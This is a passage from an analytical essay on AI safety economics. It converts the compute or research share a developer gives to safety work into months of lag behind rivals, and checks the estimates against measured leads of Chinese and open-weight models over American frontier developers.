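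The risk that a short delay will lose a model first place depends on how long models usually hold it. But the delay is two weeks whether or not that happens. That is the number to compare with a company's lead, because rank on launch day depends largely on when rivals happen to finish.

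## Adjusting for growth that slows down or speeds up

The conversions so far assume a constant growth rate, but growth across the industry may slow as chips run short, or speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Safety work can also slow the growth of the company that does it, in which case the lag gets longer every year.

If growth changes for everyone, a company can use the same formula with the new rate. If training compute grew only 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, a 20% share would set a company back 2.9 months instead of 1.7. Software progress might slow too, because companies may struggle to get enough compute for experiments, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out.

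When the growth rate changes partway through, the lag is calculated in two steps. A company that gives half its compute to safety has to double what remains, which takes 5.2 months if growth is 5x a year. If growth falls to 2.5x a year after three months, the company has gained a factor of 1.50 by then. It needs another factor of 1.34, which takes 3.8 months at the slower rate, so the total lag is 6.8 months.

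### Lags that appear once and lags that grow

A company that gives safety a constant share of its compute falls behind once and stays that far behind. If the tax falls on researchers or experiments instead, the company keeps falling further behind because its methods improve more slowly.

Take the G = 15 case, in which compute grows 5x a year and software adds a factor of 3. If safety work slows software progress by 10%, software improves by 3^0.9, or 2.69x, in a year. Effective compute multiplies by 13.4 instead of 15, so after a year the company is 12 × ln(15/13.4) / ln 15, or about half a month, behind. After two years it is a month behind. In general:

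lag added each year = 12 × slowdown × ln(software growth) / ln G

The same 10% slowdown adds 0.7 months a year at G = 50, where more of the growth comes from software. It adds nothing at G = 5, because that case has no software progress to slow.

Some taxes do both kinds of damage. In Greenblatt's model of research, cutting R&D compute by 20% slows software progress by about 10%, so a company that takes its safety compute from R&D has a lag at the start and then adds to it:

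| Growth factor G | Lag at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 15 | 1.0 months | 1.5 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 | 0.7 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 months | 2.8 months |

Fast growth gives the shortest lag at first but the longest after three years, so anyone who quotes the small lags from the fast case should also say how long the tax will last.

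If the company moves a fifth of its researchers to safety and leaves its chips where they are, the lag starts at zero. Greenblatt's model implies that software progress slows by about 12%, which adds just under 0.6 months to the lag each year at G = 15.

These figures probably overstate the lag after the first year, because a company that is behind has easier problems left to solve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the pace of improvement depends on the amount of research and on how advanced the technology already is. In industries from farming to semiconductors, each advance has made the next one harder, so steady progress has required more and more research.

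Suppose that each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same research effort produces half the percentage gain per year. A company whose research runs 10% slower then falls behind until its software is 10% less efficient than it would otherwise have been. At that point, its remaining problems are just enough easier to offset the missing effort, and it grows as fast as before. At G = 15, its lag levels off at a little under half a month, most of which builds up within two years. If progress gets harder only half as quickly (on a logarithmic scale), the lag levels off at about 0.9 months.

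Half a month a year is therefore an upper estimate for a one-off cut in research. The lag keeps growing if the company's research effort grows more slowly, for example because the tax leads it to hire fewer people every year.

### Losses that pass from one model to the next

Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that performance taxes can compound "from generation to generation" when AI systems do the alignment work for their successors. In Leike's earlier example, a 1,000% tax raised the cost of this work from 1% to 11% of the new model's cost, which causes a lag of 0.8 months at G = 5. If the tax on the next generation were ten times higher, the work would cost 101% as much as the model, and the lag would be 5.2 months. So a company can afford a very high tax on a small amount of work only if the tax doesn't keep rising.

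Leike contrasts this with searching for a single alignment method that works at any scale, which developers would pay for only once. The percentage tax would then hardly matter unless it pushed the total cost above what people could raise in time.

A loss of performance can also carry over to later models, because companies use each model to write code and generate data for the next. Suppose a tax takes 20% of every generation's effective compute, and each generation also inherits a fraction k of the previous one's lag. At G = 5, the first model is 1.7 months late. If k is 0, every later model is also 1.7 months late. If k is 0.5, the lag rises towards a limit of 3.3 months. If k is 1, the lag grows by 1.7 months each generation, so the third model is five months late. If k is above 1, the lag grows by a larger amount each generation.

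Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops a mathematical model of this kind of inheritance. It centres on a "reproduction number", which plays much the same part as the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads:

R = (gain in research productivity from a better model × fraction that survives the development process) / rate at which further progress gets harder

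The effect of a small improvement weakens over successive development cycles when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. The same equations apply to a small loss, so R determines whether the effect of an alignment tax eventually fades or grows.

The speed of progress cancels out of this condition. A company can progress very fast with R below 1 because it has many chips and researchers, and it can have R above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A company therefore can't tell from growth rates like those in the three cases whether its losses will compound. It would have to measure how much each model speeds up work on the next, and how much harder that work has become.

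Safety measures can also slow a company by reducing its income, because companies pay for chips partly out of revenue. Revenue at the leading companies (not counting Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* At G = 5, if safety measures cost a company 10% of its revenue and it therefore buys 10% fewer chips, it eventually falls 0.8 months behind and stays there. If it loses a further 10% relative to its rivals each year, it falls another 0.8 months behind each year.

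In practice the link is looser, because AI companies also buy chips with investors' money and order data centres a year or two before using them. A weak year for sales may therefore not affect training until much later. Investors might also react more strongly than you would expect from the 10% if they took slower sales as a sign that the company was losing to its rivals.

### When the required tax rises and falls

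The amount of safety work that AI needs is unlikely to stay constant, though assuming a constant tax simplifies the arithmetic. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt plots the total safety work that a dangerous technology needs against its capability. Both can be measured in money or researchers' time, so dividing safety work by capability gives the required tax at each level of capability.

The tax falls once engineers have permanently solved a problem, because the safety work levels off while spending on capability continues. It doesn't fall to zero, though. Error-correcting codes, for example, still add a small amount of extra data to every signal.

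Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak systems can't do much harm. It peaks when systems are powerful and people are still working out how to make them safe. Once that research is finished, the tax settles at a long-run level that covers only the use of known methods. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can cooperate to pay the tax. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, while one of 1,000 times the spending on capabilities would require very serious coordination. Cotton-Barratt also expects a peak to be harder to manage if it arrives suddenly or lasts a long time.

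Each level of risk that people will accept has its own curve. When engineers understand a problem well and only need more protection against accidents, these curves lie close together, so making the system somewhat safer adds little to the tax. For AI, nobody knows how hard the problem is. The curves could be far apart, and a 20% tax could be more than enough or far too little.

The lag formula works for the long-run level of the tax but not for a short peak. At G = 15, a permanent 10% overhead delays capabilities by 0.4 months, and the delay grows by about 0.2 months a year if the overhead comes out of R&D compute and slows software research. Suppose a company must instead put 90% of its R&D compute into safety for three months. The formula gives a lag of ten months for a permanent 90% share, but this company gets its chips back after three months. As with a pause in training, no capability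 arrives more than about three months late, and only the missed software research leaves a lasting lag.

In Greenblatt's model, software progress would be about 65% slower during those three months, leaving the company 0.8 months behind. Two years of the permanent 10% overhead would leave it about as far behind. The peak is still more dangerous in a close race, because for a few weeks the company is almost three months late, and a rival could overtake it in that time.

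A peak covers a range of capabilities, so its length in months depends on how quickly a company moves through them. If it covers a tenfold increase in effective compute, it lasts 17 months at G = 5 but only seven at G = 50, which leaves the company less than half as long to do the same safety work. Cotton-Barratt notes that some of this work may be possible to start only after systems reach a certain capability, and that some of it takes time to think through. Extra compute wouldn't help much with such work, and a company that wanted to finish it would have to wait.

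### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Growth has probably already sped up, at least at Anthropic. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated the 1.9x speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores mentioned earlier from this evidence.

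Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x for this figure, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

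Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Other measurements point the same way. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies that effective output per researcher more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some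 of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger speed-up in research. Software is only one part of the growth in effective compute, so it has to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

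AI progress may not yet be able to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress would still accelerate if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it seems to be rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

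### The conversion when software progress triples in speed

If software progress runs three times as fast, which is at the upper end of Cotra's range, it delivers three years of gains in one. Software that improved 3x a year now improves 27x (3 × 3 × 3). With compute still growing 5x a year, G rises from 15 to 135. Overall progress is then 1.8 times as fast (ln 135 / ln 15), close to METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic.

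| | G = 15 | G = 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Months to double effective compute | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Lag from a 20% compute share | 1.0 months | 0.5 months |
| Growth that a one-month delay forgoes | 1.25x | 1.5x |
| Compute share equivalent to a one-month delay | 20% | 34% |
| Lag added each year by 10% slower software progress | 0.5 months | 0.8 months |

Raising G from 15 to 135 roughly halves the delay from a tax on compute, but it increases the progress lost by waiting. A company that stops for a month at G = 135 gives up as much progress as it would have made in 1.8 months at G = 15. If the true speed-up is METR's lower figure of 1.4x, G is about 44, and a 20% tax on compute causes a delay of 0.7 months.

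The compute tax may only seem smaller, though, because the company may also need more safety work. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the required tax rises if companies automate capability research before safety research, and falls if they automate safety research first. Capability research seems easier to automate first because it has clearer measures of success, while safety research may need more judgment about questions that nobody can yet test.

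The November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues offer some support for this. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of safety work, so this is a fairly direct sign that AI helps less with safety work than with coding.

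Suppose AI makes capability research three times as productive and safety research only one and a half times. A company that had a 25% overhead (a 20% share) would need a 50% overhead to keep the same balance between the two. At G = 135, that overhead causes a delay of 1.0 months, the same as the original tax at G = 15. In this example, the extra safety work cancels out the reduction in delay from faster growth.

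Cotton-Barratt thinks this imbalance is most likely when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman, because it may be far better than people at some kinds of research but not others. A stronger system might be good at both, or might help companies and governments agree on how much safety work to do. Will Aldred, commenting on the post, was less hopeful. He put the chance that a superintelligent AI would handle philosophical questions well by default at 30–40%, even if it was trying to do what people wanted.

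### Limits on parallel research

AI may not keep speeding up research indefinitely, even if companies can run millions of AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual economic models leave out a limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. Doubling a factory's workers and machines at least doubles its output, but doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of new discoveries, because they may make the same discovery twice.

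Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and within a training run each step depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. A large group of AI researchers must also divide the work without repeating it, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology". The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools.

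If the tools improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, they don't hold back explosive progress. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing. The formula would then still work with a higher G.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, to find when adding agents stops helping.

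A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines one version of a standard economic formula that caps software progress at about 30 times its current pace if compute stays fixed, no matter how many AI researchers a company adds. That cap is far above the tripling in the table. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

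These limits affect how much safety work slows capability progress. If a company already runs more AI researchers than it can coordinate, it can move some of them to safety and lose almost no progress. If experiments are the bottleneck, taking chips away from them slows progress a lot, but moving AI researchers still slows it little. A 20% tax on AI labour and a 20% tax on experiments could then cause very different lags, even though the company's accounts would show the same amount of compute for both.

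### Two developers on the same accelerating curve

The G = 135 case assumes one sudden jump to a faster but steady rate. If better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, growth accelerates continuously and no single G applies.

A simple model is a curve that every developer follows, with its speed at any moment depending only on how good its own models are. Suppose effective compute takes four months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. A follower starts on the same curve three months after the leader:

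| Month | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7x |
| 7.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0x |
| 9.3 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.4x |
| 10.9 | 16 | 5.3 | 3.0x |
| 12.2 | 32 | 7.9 | 4.1x |

The follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, but the leader's advantage grows from 1.7x to 4.1x because much more progress happens in three months at the end than at the start. The lag in months is therefore a good measure of who reaches a level first, but a poor measure of how much stronger the leader is when it does.

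Early losses also last longer on this curve than the basic formula suggests. A company that loses a fifth of its effective compute in month 4 needs 1.3 months to recover it. It then stays 1.3 months behind for as long as it follows the curve, even after the doubling time falls to one month. If the faster growth had come from outside the company, the lag would have shrunk as growth sped up.

Suppose a tax slows the company's whole process by 10%. Progress that would have taken 12 months then takes 12 / 0.9, or 13.3 months. The delay is only 1.3 months, but at month 12 the company has about half the effective compute it would have had without the tax.

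An alignment tax slows all AI progress only if safety work delays chip deliveries as well as research, and few real taxes do that. If a tax slows software progress by 10% and nothing else, and growth is steady at G = 15, progress that would have taken 12 months takes 12.5.

The model also fails because much of a company's growth doesn't depend on its own AI models. Companies agree on chip delivery dates with their suppliers long in advance, and a follower can receive new chips as early as the leader does. A follower can also learn from the leader's results, so it may gain on the leader even while the leader is accelerating. In Burtsev's model, improvements that pass between companies can make progress across the whole industry self-amplifying even if R is below 1 at every company. But a leader can keep its best model for its own research, which denies followers some of these benefits and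 could widen the gap, measured in months.

The smooth curve also leaves out the time a company needs to turn one model's discoveries into a better model. In Burtsev's model, an improvement speeds up research only after it is built into a successor model, so extra chips can't push the acceleration beyond a certain rate. At that limit, a small gain multiplies by R once per development cycle, so with R equal to 2 and a four-month cycle, it doubles every four months. If the company adds a month of safety testing before its researchers may use each new model, the gain doubles every five months, and three doublings take 15 months instead of 12.

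Acceleration can also end, because R can fall back below 1 as improvements get harder to find. Progress then slows until someone finds a new approach. If this happened to both companies in the table, the follower might still be three months behind, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would shrink again.

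## Measuring real leads and checking the conversion against them

Whether a lag of a month or two is serious depends on how far apart AI developers are. The top model typically loses first place within weeks. The best Chinese developers are roughly four to eight months behind the American leaders. Several of them have a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, so their lag provides a test of the conversion formula.

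### How far open and Chinese models trail

Epoch AI used the ECI to compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

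Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was released that April. In scores published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead of o3, which came out a little over nine months before K2.5.

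Chinese models were seven months behind and open models only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two figures differ partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule in the Chinese comparison for deciding when a follower had caught up.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on school mathematics and graduate-level science. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train their models on problems that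 resemble public tests, which probably explains much of this difference. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

The Chinese company Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. It placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

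In cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests of open models from 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. The most recent figure is from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which listed GLM-5.3 as the best open model at cyber tasks and put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

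### Why eight points can mean four months or more than eight

The 8-point gap between open and closed models converts to quite different numbers of months, depending on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|
| Time since the best closed model was not significantly better | 4 months |
| Time since the best closed model did not score higher | 6 months |
| The trend of 14 ECI points a year | 6.9 months |
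| The release dates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are 8 points apart | 8.5 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average of daily lags over the period. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. So an open model can count as having caught up even when it is probably behind. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

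For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best closed models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release if only the scores count. But it scored less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in each score, so the looser rule would probably treat the two models as level, which shortens the lag.

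The trend gives 6.9 months because it spreads the closed models' progress evenly over time. The release dates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 give a longer lag because GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly reached GPT-5.5's level seven weeks earlier, scoring only half a point less. Counting from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro also gives 6.9 months.

Six or seven months is the best figure for checking the formula, because the formula gives the time a developer needs to reach the same capability. A developer can still be well short of that capability when tests can no longer tell the two models apart.

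Scores should also come from the same version of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates it when it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the May 2026 data but 161.7 in a later version, a difference equal to two months of progress at the frontier.

### Seven weeks in first place

We can learn little about the race among the leaders from their lead over the best open models. Epoch AI measured that race by how long each model kept the highest ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 seventeen models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

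Seven weeks is how long a model typically stays first, but a company's lead can last longer because the next leader may also be its own. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point more. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and the company led for 194 days in a row, or more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the uncertainty. Ignoring those changes would make several of the stays longer.

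When a rival overtakes the leading company, the time the leader spent in first place is a fair measure of its lead in released models. If one company releases a model and another releases a better one seven weeks later, the second company was seven weeks late in reaching the first model's level, at least in public, but it may then be the first to reach the next level. Two companies that keep overtaking each other can each spend half the time in first place without either having a lasting lead.

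### The test on developers with a tenth of the compute

The formula can be tested on developers that have much less compute than the leaders. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is in the same position as a company that gives 90% of its compute to safety. According to the formula, it should be 17 months behind the leaders at G = 5, 10 months at G = 15 and 7 months at G = 50.

Chinese companies are the natural test case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much over time. This matters because the formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate.

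The measured lags are mostly between four and eight months. At G = 5, the formula puts these companies more than twice as far behind as they are. It still overestimates their lag at G = 15 and is about right at G = 50.

This does not show that effective compute grows 50x a year. The formula assumes that both developers use compute equally well, but a follower can learn from the leader's models and methods. If copying lets it do as much with one chip as it could otherwise do with two, a tenth of the compute works like a fifth. The predicted lag then falls:

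| Benefit from copying | G = 5 | G = 15 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| As good as 2x the compute | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| As good as 4x the compute | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |

A lag of seven months fits all three growth cases, depending on how much the follower gains by copying. Choosing between them requires a separate estimate of that gain. Some evidence suggests that copying helps a good deal, which counts mildly against G = 50. This evidence isn't decisive, because some of these companies have far less than a tenth of a leader's compute. With a twentieth of the leader's compute, a follower at G = 50 would be nine months behind without copying and seven months behind if copying doubled the value of its compute.

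### Copying, distillation and talent

Ho considers three ways a developer with little compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can narrow the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Developers with few chips probably don't catch up with the leaders by inventing better methods. They have a strong incentive to use their chips well, and DeepSeek has produced several notable improvements. But testing a new method takes compute, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. The leaders can also pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the laws that describe how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

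Copying methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although the public knew little about how it worked. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Ho has heard that Anthropic took about two weeks. This is hearsay, but it suggests that a rival with plenty of chips and skilled staff can copy a new method much faster than a developer short of both.

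Copying has limits too. A follower that learned a leader's method on release day might still need three months to train a new model, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works. Leaders also read their rivals' papers and can study any open model, so methods spread in both directions.

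Distillation, here meaning training on a stronger model's answers, probably gives followers the greatest advantage. It takes little data by the field's standards. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could have supplied around 100 billion tokens. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

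The gain from distillation is hard to measure because it varies so much between tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, their GPQA scores rose as much as they would have with several times more pretraining compute. Matching the gain on a mathematics test would have taken at least a hundred times more. Much of the ability disappears in very small models. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 80% of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest. The distilled version with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

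Ho weakly guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold across a broad range of skills, without closing it. The observed seven-month lag fits G = 5 if "several" means about four, and G = 15 if it means two.

### Plenty of compute and late models

Having enough chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. xAI used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. It scored slightly below DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a month earlier and had used about a ninetieth of the compute.

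Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 make a similar pair:

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations |

Moonshot reached Grok 4's level less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the training compute. By the formula, it would have been 33 months behind at G = 5 and 14 months behind even at G = 50. Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which would mean that part of Moonshot's apparent progress came from xAI using more compute than it needed.

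GPT-5 is a better comparison for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months later and scored 1.8 points lower, which adds another month and a half to the lag. The total of 7.2 months is close to the formula's 7.5 months at G = 50, and much shorter than its 11 months at G = 15 and 18 months at G = 5. The comparison of whole companies showed the same pattern.

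Meta's lag has had even less to do with chips, since it is one of the world's largest buyers of them. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored below a Claude model from the previous October. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Just before Muse Spark came out, Meta's best public model was more than 17 months behind the frontier. Between the two releases, Meta had hired many researchers and set up a new AI laboratory. Its total compute can't explain why it fell so far behind or why it caught up so fast.

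These cases don't refute the formula, but they limit its use. The formula compares a company with an otherwise identical version of itself that has no alignment tax. When two different companies are compared, skill, strategy and release timing can matter more than a tenfold difference in compute.

### Why a leader has no cushion

A follower's lag is shorter because it can always learn from a better model, which a leader can't do. If a leading company gave 90% of its compute to safety, the formula's estimate that it would reach the next capability 17 months late at G = 5, or 10 months late at G = 15, is safer than the seven months suggested by the Chinese companies' experience.

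A company can shorten its lag by copying a rival only after the rival has overtaken it. Suppose a company that would have led by three months gives half of its compute to safety, which causes a lag of 5.2 months at G = 5. For the first three months, no rival has the capability either, so there is nothing to copy. Then a rival gets there, and if it releases its model or the method leaks, the company may need less than the remaining 2.2 months. Its actual lag will be between 3 and 5.2 months. It loses its lead either way, but copying can keep it from falling as far behind as the formula predicts.

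Copying also means that most leads are temporary. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. A company that releases a strong model early gains customers but also gives its rivals something to learn from, so carefully keeping the model private for a few months can slow the rivals down as well.

### Models that the public can't see

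All these measurements rely on models that outsiders can test, and companies sometimes have better ones they haven't released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Any measurement of OpenAI's lead that week would have used Astra, the weaker model.

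Leading developers can hold models back for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Mythos reached the public about 114 days after training ended, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026 and that the model's first public release was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave selected partners an earlier preview to help them find security flaws.

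These delays can make a leader's real advantage much larger than the public one. Suppose an open model is released six months after the closed model it matches. If the leader had the closed model for 114 days before releasing it, and the follower released its own model at once, the follower finished building nearly ten months after the leader. If the follower also waited a month before release, the gap is just under nine months.

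Cloutier and colleagues raise these delays because safety testing by Anthropic and OpenAI might make open models seem to catch up faster than they used to. They answer that long delays are not new, since GPT-4's was longer. That is a reasonable defence of their trend, but the size of the lead remains uncertain, because the true gap between two developers could in every period be several months longer than the gap between their releases.

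The uncertainty is worse among the leaders. A company typically stays in first place for only seven weeks, so a difference of a month or two in how long companies hold models back could reverse their order. Company A could be the first to release a model at a given capability level while company B was still testing a better one. A company that tests for longer than its rivals would then appear to have a smaller lead than it really has.

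### The current lead and the ultimate lead

A lead measured today is a current lead. For a company that plans to slow down when its models become dangerous, the lead that matters is the one it will have at that point, its ultimate lead. The two can differ a lot, and only the current lead can be measured.

How much of the lead lasts depends on where it came from. A lead based on a secret method disappears when others work the method out, while one based on compute lasts as long as the company keeps its advantage in chips. If copying doubles the value of a follower's compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is seven months behind at G = 15. With a fifth of the compute it would be four months behind, and with a twentieth, ten months.

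Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building enormous data centres, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening. It could shrink over a longer period, because Chinese companies may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or get better ones from Chinese manufacturers.

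The leaders may also gain more from AI that speeds up AI research, since they have the best models and the most chips to run them on. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects describes another possible advantage, which is that companies with closed models could train them continually on user feedback. An outside developer would find that hard to copy, because it can see a model's answers but not what millions of customers did with them.

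Some evidence suggests that followers are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the early era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

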